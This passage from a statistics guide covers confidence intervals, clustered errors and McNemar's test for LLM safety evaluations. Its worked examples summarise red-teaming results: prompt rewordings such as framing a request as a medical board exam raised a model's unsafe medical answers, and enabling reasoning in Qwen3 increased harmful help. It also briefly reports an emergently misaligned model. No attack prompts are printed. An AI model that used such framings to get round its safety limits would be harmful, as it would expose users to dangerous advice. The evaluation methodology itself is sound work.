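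Qiu found the same thing on a set of competition mathematics problems grouped by subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals had 58% coverage when the mix of groups changed between draws and 99% when it was fixed. A large ρ between groups is therefore a reason to widen an interval only if repeating the evaluation would mean drawing different groups. The medical templates meet this condition if the results are supposed to hold for questions worded differently.

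### These prompts, or prompts like them

How much repeated sampling helps depends on whether the evaluator wants the failure rate on these exact prompts or on prompts like them. For a fixed set of prompts, chance enters only through the responses. With K samples per prompt, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{NK}$$

and it shrinks towards zero as K grows. For prompts like these, the variance also includes the choice of prompts:

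$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right]$$

This is the design-effect formula from above, rearranged. Only the second term in the bracket depends on K, so extra samples cannot reduce the variance below ρp(1 − p)/N. The table shows 95% margins of error in percentage points for a failure rate of 29% and ρ = 0.5, ignoring templates and behaviours.

| Prompts and samples | Rate on these prompts | Rate on prompts like them |
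|---|---|---|
| 250 prompts, 1 sample each | ±4.0 | ±5.6 |
| 250 prompts, 3 samples each | ±2.3 | ±4.6 |
| 250 prompts, 10 samples each | ±1.3 | ±4.2 |
| 250 prompts, unlimited samples | 0 | ±4.0 |
| 750 prompts, 1 sample each | ±2.3 | ±3.2 |

The published interval is about ±3.2 points. On these assumptions, it is too wide if the result is meant to describe only these 250 questions, and too narrow if it is meant to cover similar questions as well. It would be right for an evaluation with 750 separate questions. For the same number of responses, new prompts are always at least as good as repeats, although writing and checking them usually costs more.

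An evaluator who wants the rate on the fixed prompts can calculate its standard error from the repeats. With three samples per prompt, it is √S/(3N), where S is the number of split prompts and N is the number of prompts. If 77 of 250 prompts split, the standard error is 1.2 points. With only one sample per prompt, the data cannot separate variance between prompts from variance within them. The ordinary interval is then valid for similar prompts but too wide for the fixed ones. NIST found that some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed questions of a hard science benchmark but not on the wider population of questions.

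Miller calculates how quickly the gains from repeated sampling diminish when the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes ρ one third. Compared with one sample per question, two samples reduce the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of samples can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness in the responses. In a true-or-false version of the same example, each probability then becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single sample at the normal temperature, and more samples would not reduce it. The change may also shift the average score, in which case the evaluator would be measuring a different quantity.

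Repeats are most useful for identifying which prompts a model fails on. In the refusal experiments with 20 responses per prompt, Larsen compared smaller samples with the majority label of all 20. For one small open model, a single response matched the majority on 92.5% of prompts, and three responses were enough to reach 95%. Larsen therefore recommends at least three samples per prompt. This makes each prompt's label more reliable, but three responses to each of 50 prompts still provide little information about how the model would respond to a new prompt.

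### Adjusting the Wilson interval

The simplest correction is to replace n in the Wilson formula with the effective sample size, and x with p̂ times that size. Multiplying the variance by the design effect is the same as dividing n by it, so the interval's derivation still works as long as ρ is the same for every candidate rate.

Kaur accepts this kind of substitution only as a first approximation. The design effect corrects the variance, but it does not turn correlated responses into a smaller number of independent ones. Kaur objects in particular to using an effective sample size in the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact probabilities for a whole number of independent trials. This objection applies less to the Wilson interval, which relies only on the variance and a normal approximation. Estimating ρ is a bigger problem, because the estimate is unreliable when a cell has few failures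 and impossible when it has none.

In that situation an evaluator can assume ρ = 1 and use the number of prompts as n. Three of Buskila's altered wordings each produced no failures in 150 responses to the emergency questions. The published upper limit for each is 2.5%, but with n = 50 it is 7.1%. The higher limit may well be too high, but similarity between repeated responses cannot make it too low.

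### Clustered standard errors

Social scientists have long used standard errors that allow for clusters, and Miller's 2024 paper brought the advice to language model evaluations. The method adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Bigl(\sum_i (y_{ic}-\hat p)\Bigr)^2}$$

Here y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and c runs over the clusters. If responses in the same cluster tend to have the same outcome, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate ρ. When every prompt has the same number of samples, the method amounts to calculating one failure rate per prompt and applying the usual standard error formula to those N rates.

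Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on results from Anthropic's models. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on a mathematics test that translates each of 250 questions into ten languages. It was 3.05 times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as large on another reading test.

Clustered standard errors account for the correlation between responses to the same prompt, but they share the textbook interval's weaknesses. If no response fails, every deviation is zero and so is the standard error. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small evaluations in which questions came in groups of varying difficulty. Neither the textbook intervals nor the clustered ones reached their nominal coverage.

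### The bootstrap over prompts

The bootstrap accounts for clustering if an evaluator resamples whole prompts, each with all its responses, instead of individual responses. Buskila used this method for the differences between wordings, but not for the failure rates.

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, used Wilson intervals in an audit of which brands AI assistants recommend. They warn that these intervals are too narrow when responses to the same prompt resemble each other. For the part of the study with 750 runs on 50 prompts per cell, they resampled prompts instead, and the intervals became noticeably wider.

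Treating repeated answers to the same prompt as independent can make a confidence interval much too narrow. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained a model on narrow bad advice and found that 27.7% of its 2,100 answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The answers came from only 83 prompts, and more than half came from eight of them. With the prompt as the unit of analysis, the 95% interval is 21.3% to 34.6%. A Wilson interval that treated all 2,100 answers as independent would be 25.8% to 29.7%, less than a third as wide.

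Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested how many steps ahead four models could reason about an opponent in simple games. Each model played every combination of game, opponent and type of information 20 times. For accuracy, bootstrap intervals that resampled whole combinations were a median of 4.1 times wider than Wilson intervals across the four models, and 7.6 times wider when all models were pooled.

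With 20 trials per cluster, the design effect can't be much more than 20, so the interval can widen by a factor of about 4.5 at most. A factor of 4.1 implies that ρ was around 0.8, which is plausible at the low temperature Zhang and Sarkar used. When they pooled the four models, each combination held about 80 trials, which raised the maximum factor to about 8.9. But they chose the combinations deliberately rather than at random. The wider intervals therefore make sense for claims about similar games and opponents, but overstate the uncertainty about accuracy on the combinations tested.

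The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of clusters. In Qiu's mathematics experiment, resampling whole templates gave 97% coverage with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On the software benchmark, coverage fell from 91% with eight repositories to 53% with two. With one repository it was zero, because every resampled dataset contained only that repository. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of how messages between AI agents affect their safety, had only 12 task clusters in one comparison and warns that even its adjusted intervals should be read with caution. It also recalculated its results with each cluster left out in turn. This can reveal whether a result depends on a single cluster, but it doesn't make up for having few tasks.

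Resampling prompts handles rare failures poorly, even when there are many prompts. If only one prompt out of 50 ever fails, 36% of the resampled datasets will omit it and show no failures. If no prompt fails, the interval has zero width, as it does when an evaluator resamples single responses.

### Modelling how prompts differ

A *beta-binomial model* accounts for variation both between prompts and between samples of the same prompt. Each prompt has a failure probability θ, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and each of its K labels is a failure with probability θ. The average failure rate is α/(α + β), and the intraclass correlation is 1/(α + β + 1). The evaluator fits both parameters to the number of failures on each prompt and reports an interval for the average rate.

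The model shows what a design effect can only approximate. Take a model with a true failure rate of 2% and test it on 50 prompts, three times each. If the responses are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 4.8%. If ρ = 1, it is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. For ρ = 0.5, the beta-binomial parameters are 0.02 and 0.98, and the chance that one prompt produces no failures in three samples is

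$$\frac{0.98}{1}\times\frac{1.98}{2}\times\frac{2.98}{3} = 0.964$$

Raising this to the power of 50 gives 15.8%. Treating the data as 75 independent responses, the effective sample size here, would give 22%. The shortcut therefore overcorrects in this example.

Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model for reporting results from clustered safety tests. Bowyer and colleagues favour Bayesian models for clustered questions because they extend easily to groups and their intervals do not collapse to zero width when every label is the same. With few failures, though, the data barely constrain ρ, and the interval depends heavily on the prior. Their simulation also generated its clusters from a beta-binomial model, so it does not test how well the method works when prompts differ in some other way, such as when nearly all are safe and a handful always fail.

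*Mixed models* use the same idea but can include several kinds of grouping, such as prompts within templates, along with effects for models and conditions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) apply them to 22 language models on three benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full report behind NIST's announcement. When a mixed model fits well, its intervals for performance on similar questions are narrower than those from simple averages. However, it requires more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

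When an evaluation has too few templates or other sources to show how much they differ, evaluators can estimate the differences from earlier results. Qiu estimated ρ from separate pilot data and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% on the mathematics problems, and to about 95% on the software tasks, even with a single repository. The correction did not work for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage was as low as 76%. This exception matters because safety evaluators sometimes count a prompt as failed if any of its samples fails.

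### Reports that leave the unit unclear

Kaur found this problem in the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model. The card reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. With the prompt as the unit, the exact 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could have been anywhere from 4 in 1,640 (0.24%) to 20 in 1,640 (1.2%).

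Only the rate per response describes what a user sees when asking once. The share of prompts with at least one failure rises with the number of samples. A prompt with a 10% chance of failure has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five tries, so this share is not directly comparable between evaluations that draw different numbers of samples. Kaur asks evaluators to report the unit they counted, the number of samples per prompt, and either ρ or the effective sample size.

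A very large test set can hide the same problem. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) tested software that blocks dangerous messages and actions by AI agents. A program generated 10,000 legitimate cases per cell from templates, and the main filter blocked none of them. The Wilson upper limit for the false-alarm rate is 0.038%.

That calculation assumes 10,000 independent cases, but Metere reports hundreds of variants per category. A filter with fixed rules will treat close copies alike. If the legitimate cases had 300 distinct forms and each counted as one independent case, the upper limit would be 1.3%, over 30 times higher. Metere calculates that a million cases would lower the limit to a few in a million, but more cases from the same templates would not show how the filter handles other kinds of messages. Metere therefore describes the result as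 a check on patterns the filter was built to handle, and tests the filter separately on messages written by language models.

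## Did one condition cause more failures than another on the same prompts?

An evaluator who runs the same prompts under two conditions gets a pair of outcomes for each prompt. Computing a separate interval for each failure rate ignores this pairing and loses much of the evidence about whether the condition made a difference.

### The table of paired outcomes

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small reasoning model to refuse more harmful requests and checked whether the training had made it worse at mathematics. Of 200 competition problems, the original model solved 186, and a version trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, solved 176. Here the two conditions are the two versions of the model, and a failure is an unsolved problem.

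| | Trained model: pass | Trained model: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model: pass | 170 | b = 16 | 186 |
| Original model: failure | c = 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

In general, let a be the number of prompts that fail under both conditions. The failure rate is (a + c)/n under the baseline and (a + b)/n under the other condition, so the difference is

$$\frac{a+b}{n}-\frac{a+c}{n}=\frac{b-c}{n}$$

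The difference in failure rates is (16 − 6)/200, or 5 percentage points. It comes entirely from the 22 discordant prompts, which failed under one condition and passed under the other. Prompts that failed under both conditions cancel out, and prompts that passed under both add nothing to either failure count.

Reading the responses in those pairs can also explain the difference. The trained model gave no final answer on 14 of the 16 problems that only the original model solved, so unfinished responses accounted for much of the loss.

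Sources define b and c differently. ratesci's *Paired contrasts*, the guide to an R package for comparing proportions, defines b as the number of pairs in which the event happens under A but not under B. If the event is a failure and A is the baseline, that is the opposite of the definition used here. Swapping b and c reverses the sign of the difference but doesn't change the p-value.

### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the question

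The 95% Wilson intervals for the two failure rates, 4.2% to 11.4% and 8.2% to 17.2%, overlap. The evidence for a difference also depends on how many problems fail under both conditions, which the intervals don't take into account. Three possible tables with 14 and 24 failures show how the evidence can vary. The last column gives the exact p-value derived in the next part.

| Problems both models fail | b | c | Exact p-value |
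|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 8 (the real result) | 16 | 6 | 0.052 |
| 0 | 24 | 14 | 0.14 |

In the first row, every result that changed got worse. In the last row, the two models fail on completely different problems, and the 24-to-14 imbalance could easily be due to chance.

The standard error of the paired difference has the same dependence on b and c:

$$\text{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

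For the mathematics problems it is 2.3 points, whereas two independent sets of 200 problems with the same failure rates would give 2.9. Pairing lowers this figure whenever the two conditions tend to fail on the same prompts. Latif and colleagues also report an unpaired test of the mathematics results, which gives a p-value of 0.088 instead of 0.052.

### Deriving McNemar's test

The null hypothesis is that the true failure rate is the same under both conditions. A randomly chosen prompt is then as likely to change from pass to failure as from failure to pass. So if d = b + c is the number of discordant pairs, b follows a binomial distribution with d trials and a probability of one half.

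The exact test adds up the probabilities of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, and doubles the sum to allow for both directions:

$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{d}{i}\frac{1}{2^d}$$

If b = c, the formula gives more than 1, and the p-value is taken as 1. In 22 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of six heads or fewer is 2.6%, so p = 0.052 for the mathematics results.

Such sums were laborious before computers. McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave formulas that avoid them and pointed out that one is equivalent to a chi-square test. Under the null hypothesis, b has mean d/2 and variance d/4. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

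$$z=\frac{b-d/2}{\sqrt{d/4}}=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

For large d, z is approximately normal, so its square, (b − c)²/(b + c), approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds 3.84.

The normal curve is smooth, but b can only be a whole number. Many programs therefore apply a continuity correction, which moves b half a step towards its mean. This reduces the gap between b and c by one:

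$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

The *mid-p* version uses the exact binomial probabilities but counts only half the probability of the observed split. After doubling, the mid-p value equals the exact p-value minus the probability of the observed split, provided b and c differ.

The table applies all four versions to the mathematics problems and to Buskila's medical comparison, discussed below.

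| Version | 16 against 6 | 69 against 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.052 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Mid-p | 0.035 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Chi-square | 0.033 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | 0.055 | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

### Which version to use

For the mathematics problems, whether the p-value is below 0.05 depends on the version of the test. The exact test is strict because its p-value can take only certain values. With 22 discordant pairs, it rejects only when the smaller count is five or less, so its false-positive rate is 1.7% rather than the 5% the evaluator was willing to accept. The continuity correction approximates the exact test and has the same problem.

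The mid-p test also rejects when the smaller count is six, which gives it a false-positive rate of 5.2%. The rate can be higher with fewer discordant pairs. It is 6.3% with 5 pairs and 7.0% with 8, compared with 0% and 0.8% for the exact test. With 6 and 7 pairs, both tests have rates of 3.1% and 1.6%. But the number of discordant pairs varies from one evaluation to the next, so the high and low rates largely average out.

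*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares the false-positive rates and power of these four versions and of a much more laborious exact test that does not treat d as fixed. It favours the mid-p and plain chi-square versions over the usual exact one. According to lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2018), an ideal p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when the null hypothesis is true, and mid-p values come close to this. The mid-p test can exceed the nominal error rate, but usually only slightly.

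The mid-p test is a better default than the exact test, even for safety work, unless the evaluator needs a guaranteed limit on false positives. The null hypothesis here is usually that a condition does no harm, so an unnecessarily strict test misses real increases in failures. Neither Python's statsmodels library nor R's built-in function uses the mid-p test by default; the first computes the exact test and the second applies the continuity correction.

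Some researchers choose the version of McNemar's test according to d. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares programs that label medical papers, uses the mid-p version when there are fewer than 20 discordant pairs and the chi-square version otherwise. Software can now compute mid-p values for any d, so there is little reason to switch.

Arawjo tested the exact and mid-p versions in the evalstats simulations, which used evaluations of 20 to 100 items with a range of pass rates and correlations between the two conditions. To create a true null hypothesis from real benchmark results, the simulation randomly swapped the two models' scores on each item.

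| Test | False positives, simulated | Power, simulated | False positives, real results | Power, real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact McNemar | 1.0% | 28.4% | 1.7% | 29.0% |
| Mid-p McNemar | 1.9% | 33.2% | 3.2% | 33.5% |
| Bootstrap | 2.9% | 37.0% | 4.7% | 36.8% |

The mid-p version detected more real differences, and its false-positive rate averaged well below 5%. The rate rose from 0.9% with 20 simulated items to 3.2% with 100, because small evaluations often have too few discordant pairs for the test to reject anything. Its highest rate in any scenario was 7.7%, but each scenario had only 300 simulated datasets, so a test with a true rate of 5% will sometimes come out near 8%. The bootstrap's highest rate was 11.0%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

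Arawjo found the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which researchers normally use for numerical scores, slightly more powerful still, with 35.4% power and 2.7% false positives on simulated data. But when every score is 0 or 1, all the non-zero differences have the same rank, so the usual normal approximation to Wilcoxon's test reduces to (b − c)/√(b + c), the plain chi-square version of McNemar's test. Arawjo chose mid-p as the package's default partly because Wilcoxon's results disagreed with the confidence interval printed beside them about three times as often as mid-p's did.

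### The smallest p-value a comparison can reach

The most extreme result possible with d discordant pairs is that all of them go the same way. The exact two-sided p-value is then

$$2\times\frac{1}{2^d}=2^{1-d}$$

The number of discordant pairs limits how small the exact McNemar test's p-value can be. With five pairs the minimum is 0.0625, so the test cannot reach 0.05 even if all five changed from pass to failure. With six pairs the minimum is 0.031. Other versions of the test have different minimums.

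| Discordant pairs | Exact | Mid-p | Chi-square | Chi-square, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.046 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.074 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.023 |

The number of prompts does not appear in the formula, so five discordant pairs give the same minimum p-value in an evaluation with 10,000 prompts as in one with 50. A stricter cut-off requires more discordant pairs. The exact test needs at least ten to reach 0.002, which is 0.05 divided by 25.

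Parts of the medical grid cannot meet even the ordinary requirement. On the emergency questions, the model failed in 3 of 150 baseline responses and in none when the question was repeated three times. If each question gets the majority label of its three responses, at most one question fails at baseline, so there is at most one discordant pair. The exact p-value is then 1, regardless of how the wording affects the underlying failure rate.

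### The medical model: 69 new failures, 2 resolved

The most effective of Buskila's altered wordings presents the question as one from a medical board exam that the user is stuck on. Buskila took the majority label of the three responses to each question under each wording, which gives 250 pairs. (The next section covers how majority votes affect the test when a model's answers vary.) The exam wording turned 69 passes into failures and 2 failures into passes. The other 179 questions kept the same outcome.

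With the continuity correction, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|69-2|-1)^2}{69+2}=\frac{66^2}{71}=61.35$$

and the p-value is about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The exact test needs the chance of two heads or fewer in 71 tosses:

$$p=\frac{2\,(1+71+2485)}{2^{71}}\approx2.2\times10^{-18}$$

Buskila's published p-value is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, adjusted for testing five wordings. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure multiplies the smallest of five p-values by five, and five times the continuity-corrected p-value of 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the published analysis evidently used the continuity correction. The unadjusted continuity-corrected p-value is more than 2,000 times the exact one because the normal approximation is poor so far out in the tail, but the difference would not change any reasonable decision.

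The tiny p-values also depend on treating the 250 questions as independent, which they are not. In the extreme case where each template produced ten questions and all ten always changed together, the design effect would be 10, the plain chi-square statistic would fall from 63.2 to about 6.3, and the p-value would rise to about 0.01. That would still support the conclusion that the exam wording increases failures, but a p-value like 10⁻¹⁸ greatly overstates how certain it is.

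Pooling the five prohibited behaviours hides where the increase comes from. The exam wording raised the failure rate by 54 points for drug doses and 51 points for diagnoses, but by only 4 points for drug combinations, where the baseline was already 87%. The rate barely changed for emergency questions.

Opposite effects can also cancel in McNemar's test, which measures only the imbalance between changes in each direction. Another wording tells the model that the user's doctor has already recommended something unsafe, and asks whether it agrees. This raised the failure rate for treatment questions from 5% to 47% but lowered it for drug combinations from 87% to 51%, apparently because asking for agreement prompted the model to object. Overall, the doctor wording increased failures by 14.7 points. Repeating the question three times increased them by only 8.3 points, yet both comparisons have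 an adjusted p-value of 0.00023. If the doctor wording's effects had balanced exactly, its p-value would have been 1, even though it had changed the model's behaviour on many questions.

### How large is the change?

A p-value combines the size of a difference with the amount of data, so evaluators should also report the difference itself with an interval. One good choice for paired outcomes is the *Bonett-Price* interval, which adds one prompt to b and one to c before applying the textbook formula:

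$$\frac{b-c}{n+2}\pm\frac{z}{n+2}\sqrt{b+c+2-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n+2}}$$

For the exam wording, the observed difference is 67/250, or 26.8 points, with a 95% interval of 20.8 to 32.4 points. Buskila reports a slightly smaller increase, 24.0 points with an interval of 19.1 to 28.9, because that estimate uses all the responses instead of majority labels.

Adding two prompts also prevents the interval from shrinking to zero width. If all 50 prompts pass under both conditions, the textbook interval for the difference is ±0 points, while the Bonett-Price interval is ±5.3 points.

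*Newcombe's* interval combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates and adjusts for the correlation between the paired outcomes. Let p̂₁ be the baseline failure rate, with upper Wilson limit u₁, and p̂₂ the rate under the other condition, with lower limit l₂. In its simplest form, the lower limit for the difference is

$$(\hat p_2-\hat p_1)-\sqrt{(\hat p_2-l_2)^2-2\varphi(\hat p_2-l_2)(u_1-\hat p_1)+(u_1-\hat p_1)^2}$$

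where φ is the correlation. The upper limit uses u₂ and l₁ in the same way. On the mathematics problems φ is 0.38 and the interval is 0.4 to 9.9 points, compared with 0.2 to 9.7 from Bonett-Price. Both exclude zero, in line with the mid-p test but not the exact one.

Readers can often calculate the Bonett-Price interval from a published paper because it requires only b, c and n, whereas Newcombe's method requires all four counts in the paired table. NCSS's software manual *Two Correlated Proportions (McNemar Test)* offers four intervals for the difference and cites Newcombe's 1998 comparison of ten.

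Arawjo compared several of them in simulations of paired pass-or-fail data with 15 to 100 items. In some scenarios, nearly all the changes went in one direction by design. Widths are in percentage points.

| Interval for the difference | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett-Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 26.1 |
| Newcombe | 97.8% | 91.0% | 27.4 |
| Bayesian, paired | 97.4% | 89.0% | 26.7 |
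| Textbook, ignoring the pairing | 91.7% | 15.0% | 28.3 |
| Bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 18.6 |

The textbook interval that ignores pairing is the widest in the table, yet it misses the true difference more often than the paired methods do. The bootstrap has poor coverage because a small sample with few or no discordant pairs leaves almost no variation to resample. Its coverage was 63% with 15 items and 89% with 100. On real results, coverage rose to about 83% and 96%, so the lopsided scenarios explain part of the problem.

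Arawjo chose Bonett-Price as the default. A modified interval by May and Johnson was narrower, averaging 21.4 points, but its coverage fell to 80% in the worst scenario. The Bayesian interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommended, was slower to compute and had a lower minimum coverage. Bonett-Price and Newcombe differ too little to matter in practice, and both are somewhat wider than necessary in small samples.

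The ratio b/c describes the direction of the changes. For the exam wording it is 69/2, or 34.5 new failures for each resolved one. An interval for the ratio comes from the Wilson interval for b/(b + c), the share of discordant pairs that got worse. Each limit π of that interval becomes π/(1 − π) for the ratio. For 69 of 71 the Wilson interval is 90.3% to 99.2%, which gives a ratio of about 9 to 128. The upper limit is so high because only two failures were resolved. When c is zero, the ratio is infinite, but its lower limit is b/3.84.

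The ratio b/c doesn't measure how common the changes are, since 69 changes in one direction and 2 in the other give 34.5 whether there are 250 prompts or 25,000. It also differs from the odds ratio in an ordinary regression, such as the 4.9 that Buskila's regression gives for the exam wording. That odds ratio compares the odds of failure across all questions about a behaviour, while b/c compares outcomes on the same question. Averaging over easy and hard questions pulls an odds ratio towards 1, and taking majority votes pushes b/c away from 1. The failure rate less than doubled, but readers can easily mistake 34.5 for a 34-fold increase, so a report should give the paired difference first.

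### Thinking on and off in Qwen3

Latif and colleagues used McNemar's test in a larger safety comparison of Qwen3, a family of open models with a setting that makes them write out their reasoning before answering. They tested four model sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, and collected one response per prompt with the setting on and one with it off. The setting does not change a model's weights, so different training cannot explain a difference between the two modes.

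The prompts came from two public sets of harmful requests, 1,200 from AILuminate and 436 from SORRY-Bench. A loading error left out four others. A Claude model judged whether each final answer gave substantial help with the harmful request. The table shows the failure rates, followed by the paired results for prompts with an answer in both modes. Differences are in percentage points, with bootstrap intervals.

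| Size | Thinking off | Thinking on | Pairs | b − c | Paired difference | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | 1,607 | 99 | 6.2 (3.9 to 8.4) | < 0.001 |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 1,624 | 150 | 9.2 (7.1 to 11.4) | < 0.001 |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 1,604 | 51 | 3.2 (1.5 to 4.9) | < 0.001 |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 1,626 | 28 | 1.7 (0.1 to 3.4) | 0.0535 |

Thinking increased failures at every model size. For the 4B model, the Wilson intervals overlap (14.7% to 18.3% and 17.1% to 20.9%), but the paired p-value is below 0.001, so checking only for overlap could have missed the difference.

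At 8B the bootstrap interval excludes zero, but the exact p-value is 0.0535, just above 0.05. Latif and colleagues note that two procedures can disagree near a threshold. Here the disagreement is mostly due to the strictness of the exact test. A difference of 28 with that p-value is only compatible with b = 112 and c = 84. For those counts, the plain chi-square statistic is 28²/196 = 4.00, which gives p = 0.046, and the mid-p value is also 0.046. A result this close to the threshold doesn't justify much confidence either way, and it is certainly not evidence that thinking is harmless in the largest model.

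With thinking on, a model sometimes never finishes its reasoning and so gives no final answer. This happened on at most 2% of prompts, and the paired analysis left those prompts out. Excluding them can bias the comparison because they were not typical. At 0.6B, 29 prompts had no answer with thinking on, and the published counts imply that 21 of them (72%) had failed with thinking off, compared with 47% of all prompts.

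Treating a missing answer as a pass would be no better, since an unfinished response is not a refusal. In a more extreme example from Latif and colleagues, VibeThinker-3B, the reasoning model they later retrained, answered only 765 of the 1,200 AILuminate prompts. It failed on 18.3% of the prompts it answered, and counting every missing answer as safe would lower its failure rate to 11.7%.

An evaluator can check how much the missing answers matter by counting them all as passes, then all as failures. For the 0.6B model, counting all 29 as passes reduces the difference from 6.2 to 4.8 points, which is still a clear increase. For the 8B model, ten missing answers determine whether the difference is significant at the 0.05 level. With thinking off, two of those prompts had failed and eight had passed. If all ten count as passes, 112 prompts failed only with thinking on and 86 failed only with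 thinking off, which gives a chi-square p-value of 0.065. If they count as failures, the totals are 120 and 84, and the p-value is 0.012.

Latif and colleagues also used a measure that counts a response as a failure if either the reasoning or the answer contains harmful help. It doesn't require a final answer, so it includes nearly every prompt. On this measure, thinking increased failures by 5.2 to 13.4 points, with a p-value below 10⁻⁷ at every model size. Part of that increase comes from the measure itself, because visible reasoning gives the judge a second text that it can label as harmful. The measure is appropriate when users can read the reasoning, as they can with open models, but comparing final answers is the fairer test of whether thinking makes the model more willing to give harmful help.

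## What does McNemar's test mean when a model's answers vary from run to run?

When Latif and colleagues switched thinking on in the 8B version of Qwen3, 196 of 1,626 prompts changed outcome. Some of these discordant pairs would have appeared even with thinking left off, because responses vary at random. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many would appear if the same test were repeated without changing the setting.

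### How often two identical runs disagree

Suppose a prompt fails with probability θ, and an evaluator samples it twice under the same condition. The outcomes differ if the prompt passes and then fails, or fails and then passes. Each sequence has probability θ(1 − θ), so

$$P(\text{disagree}) = 2\theta(1-\theta)$$

If each of 200 prompts fails 5% of the time, two runs of the same model have a 9.5% chance of disagreeing on any given prompt. They produce 19 discordant pairs on average, split about evenly between the two directions. Each run has 10 failures on average, and 9.5 of them are on prompts that pass in the other run. So if nearly all the old failures disappear after a developer patches a model, chance alone may explain it.

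Disagreement is less common when failures concentrate on particular prompts. Its average rate across prompts is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), where p is the overall failure rate and ρ is the intraclass correlation. At the same 5% failure rate, ρ = 0.5 halves the expected number of discordant pairs to 9.5, and ρ = 1 reduces it to zero.

### Asymmetry and instability

McNemar's test compares b with c, the numbers of prompts whose results change in each direction, so it can detect an imbalance between them but doesn't measure how many results changed overall. If 50 of 200 prompts change from pass to failure and another 50 change from failure to pass, the p-value is 1, even though half the results changed.

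Two situations could produce that result. Every prompt might fail half the time under both conditions, in which case the condition has no effect. Or the condition might make 50 safe prompts fail every time and 50 failing prompts pass every time.

*After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) has the same ambiguity. It gave an AI agent the record of an earlier failed task, either unchanged or repaired. In one set of 100 new tasks, ten failed with the original record but succeeded with the repaired one, and ten did the reverse, so the success rate stayed at 45%. Zhang and Lin conclude that the repair helped some tasks and harmed others. But with ρ = 0.6, two runs with the same record would also disagree on about 20 tasks.

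Repeated runs can separate the two explanations. Let θ be a prompt's failure probability under the baseline and φ its probability under the other condition. The chance that its outcome changes is

$$\theta(1-\varphi)+\varphi(1-\theta)=\theta(1-\theta)+\varphi(1-\varphi)+(\varphi-\theta)^2$$

The first two terms on the right come from random responses, and the last comes from a real change in the prompt. Now let D_AB be the share of prompts that change between the conditions, D_AA the share that change between two baseline runs, and D_BB the share that change between two runs of the other condition. Averaging over prompts gives

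$$\text{average of }(\varphi-\theta)^2 = D_{AB}-\frac{D_{AA}+D_{BB}}{2}$$

In the 50-against-50 example, D_AB is 0.5. The estimated real change is zero if repeats of each condition also disagree on half the prompts, and 0.5 if the repeats agree perfectly. Repeating only the baseline is a useful first comparison, but it can mislead when the other condition makes the model's answers vary more. An evaluator who already has three samples per prompt needs no extra runs, because the expected disagreement within a condition is two thirds of the share of prompts whose three outcomes are not all the same.

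### Reporting total change beside net change

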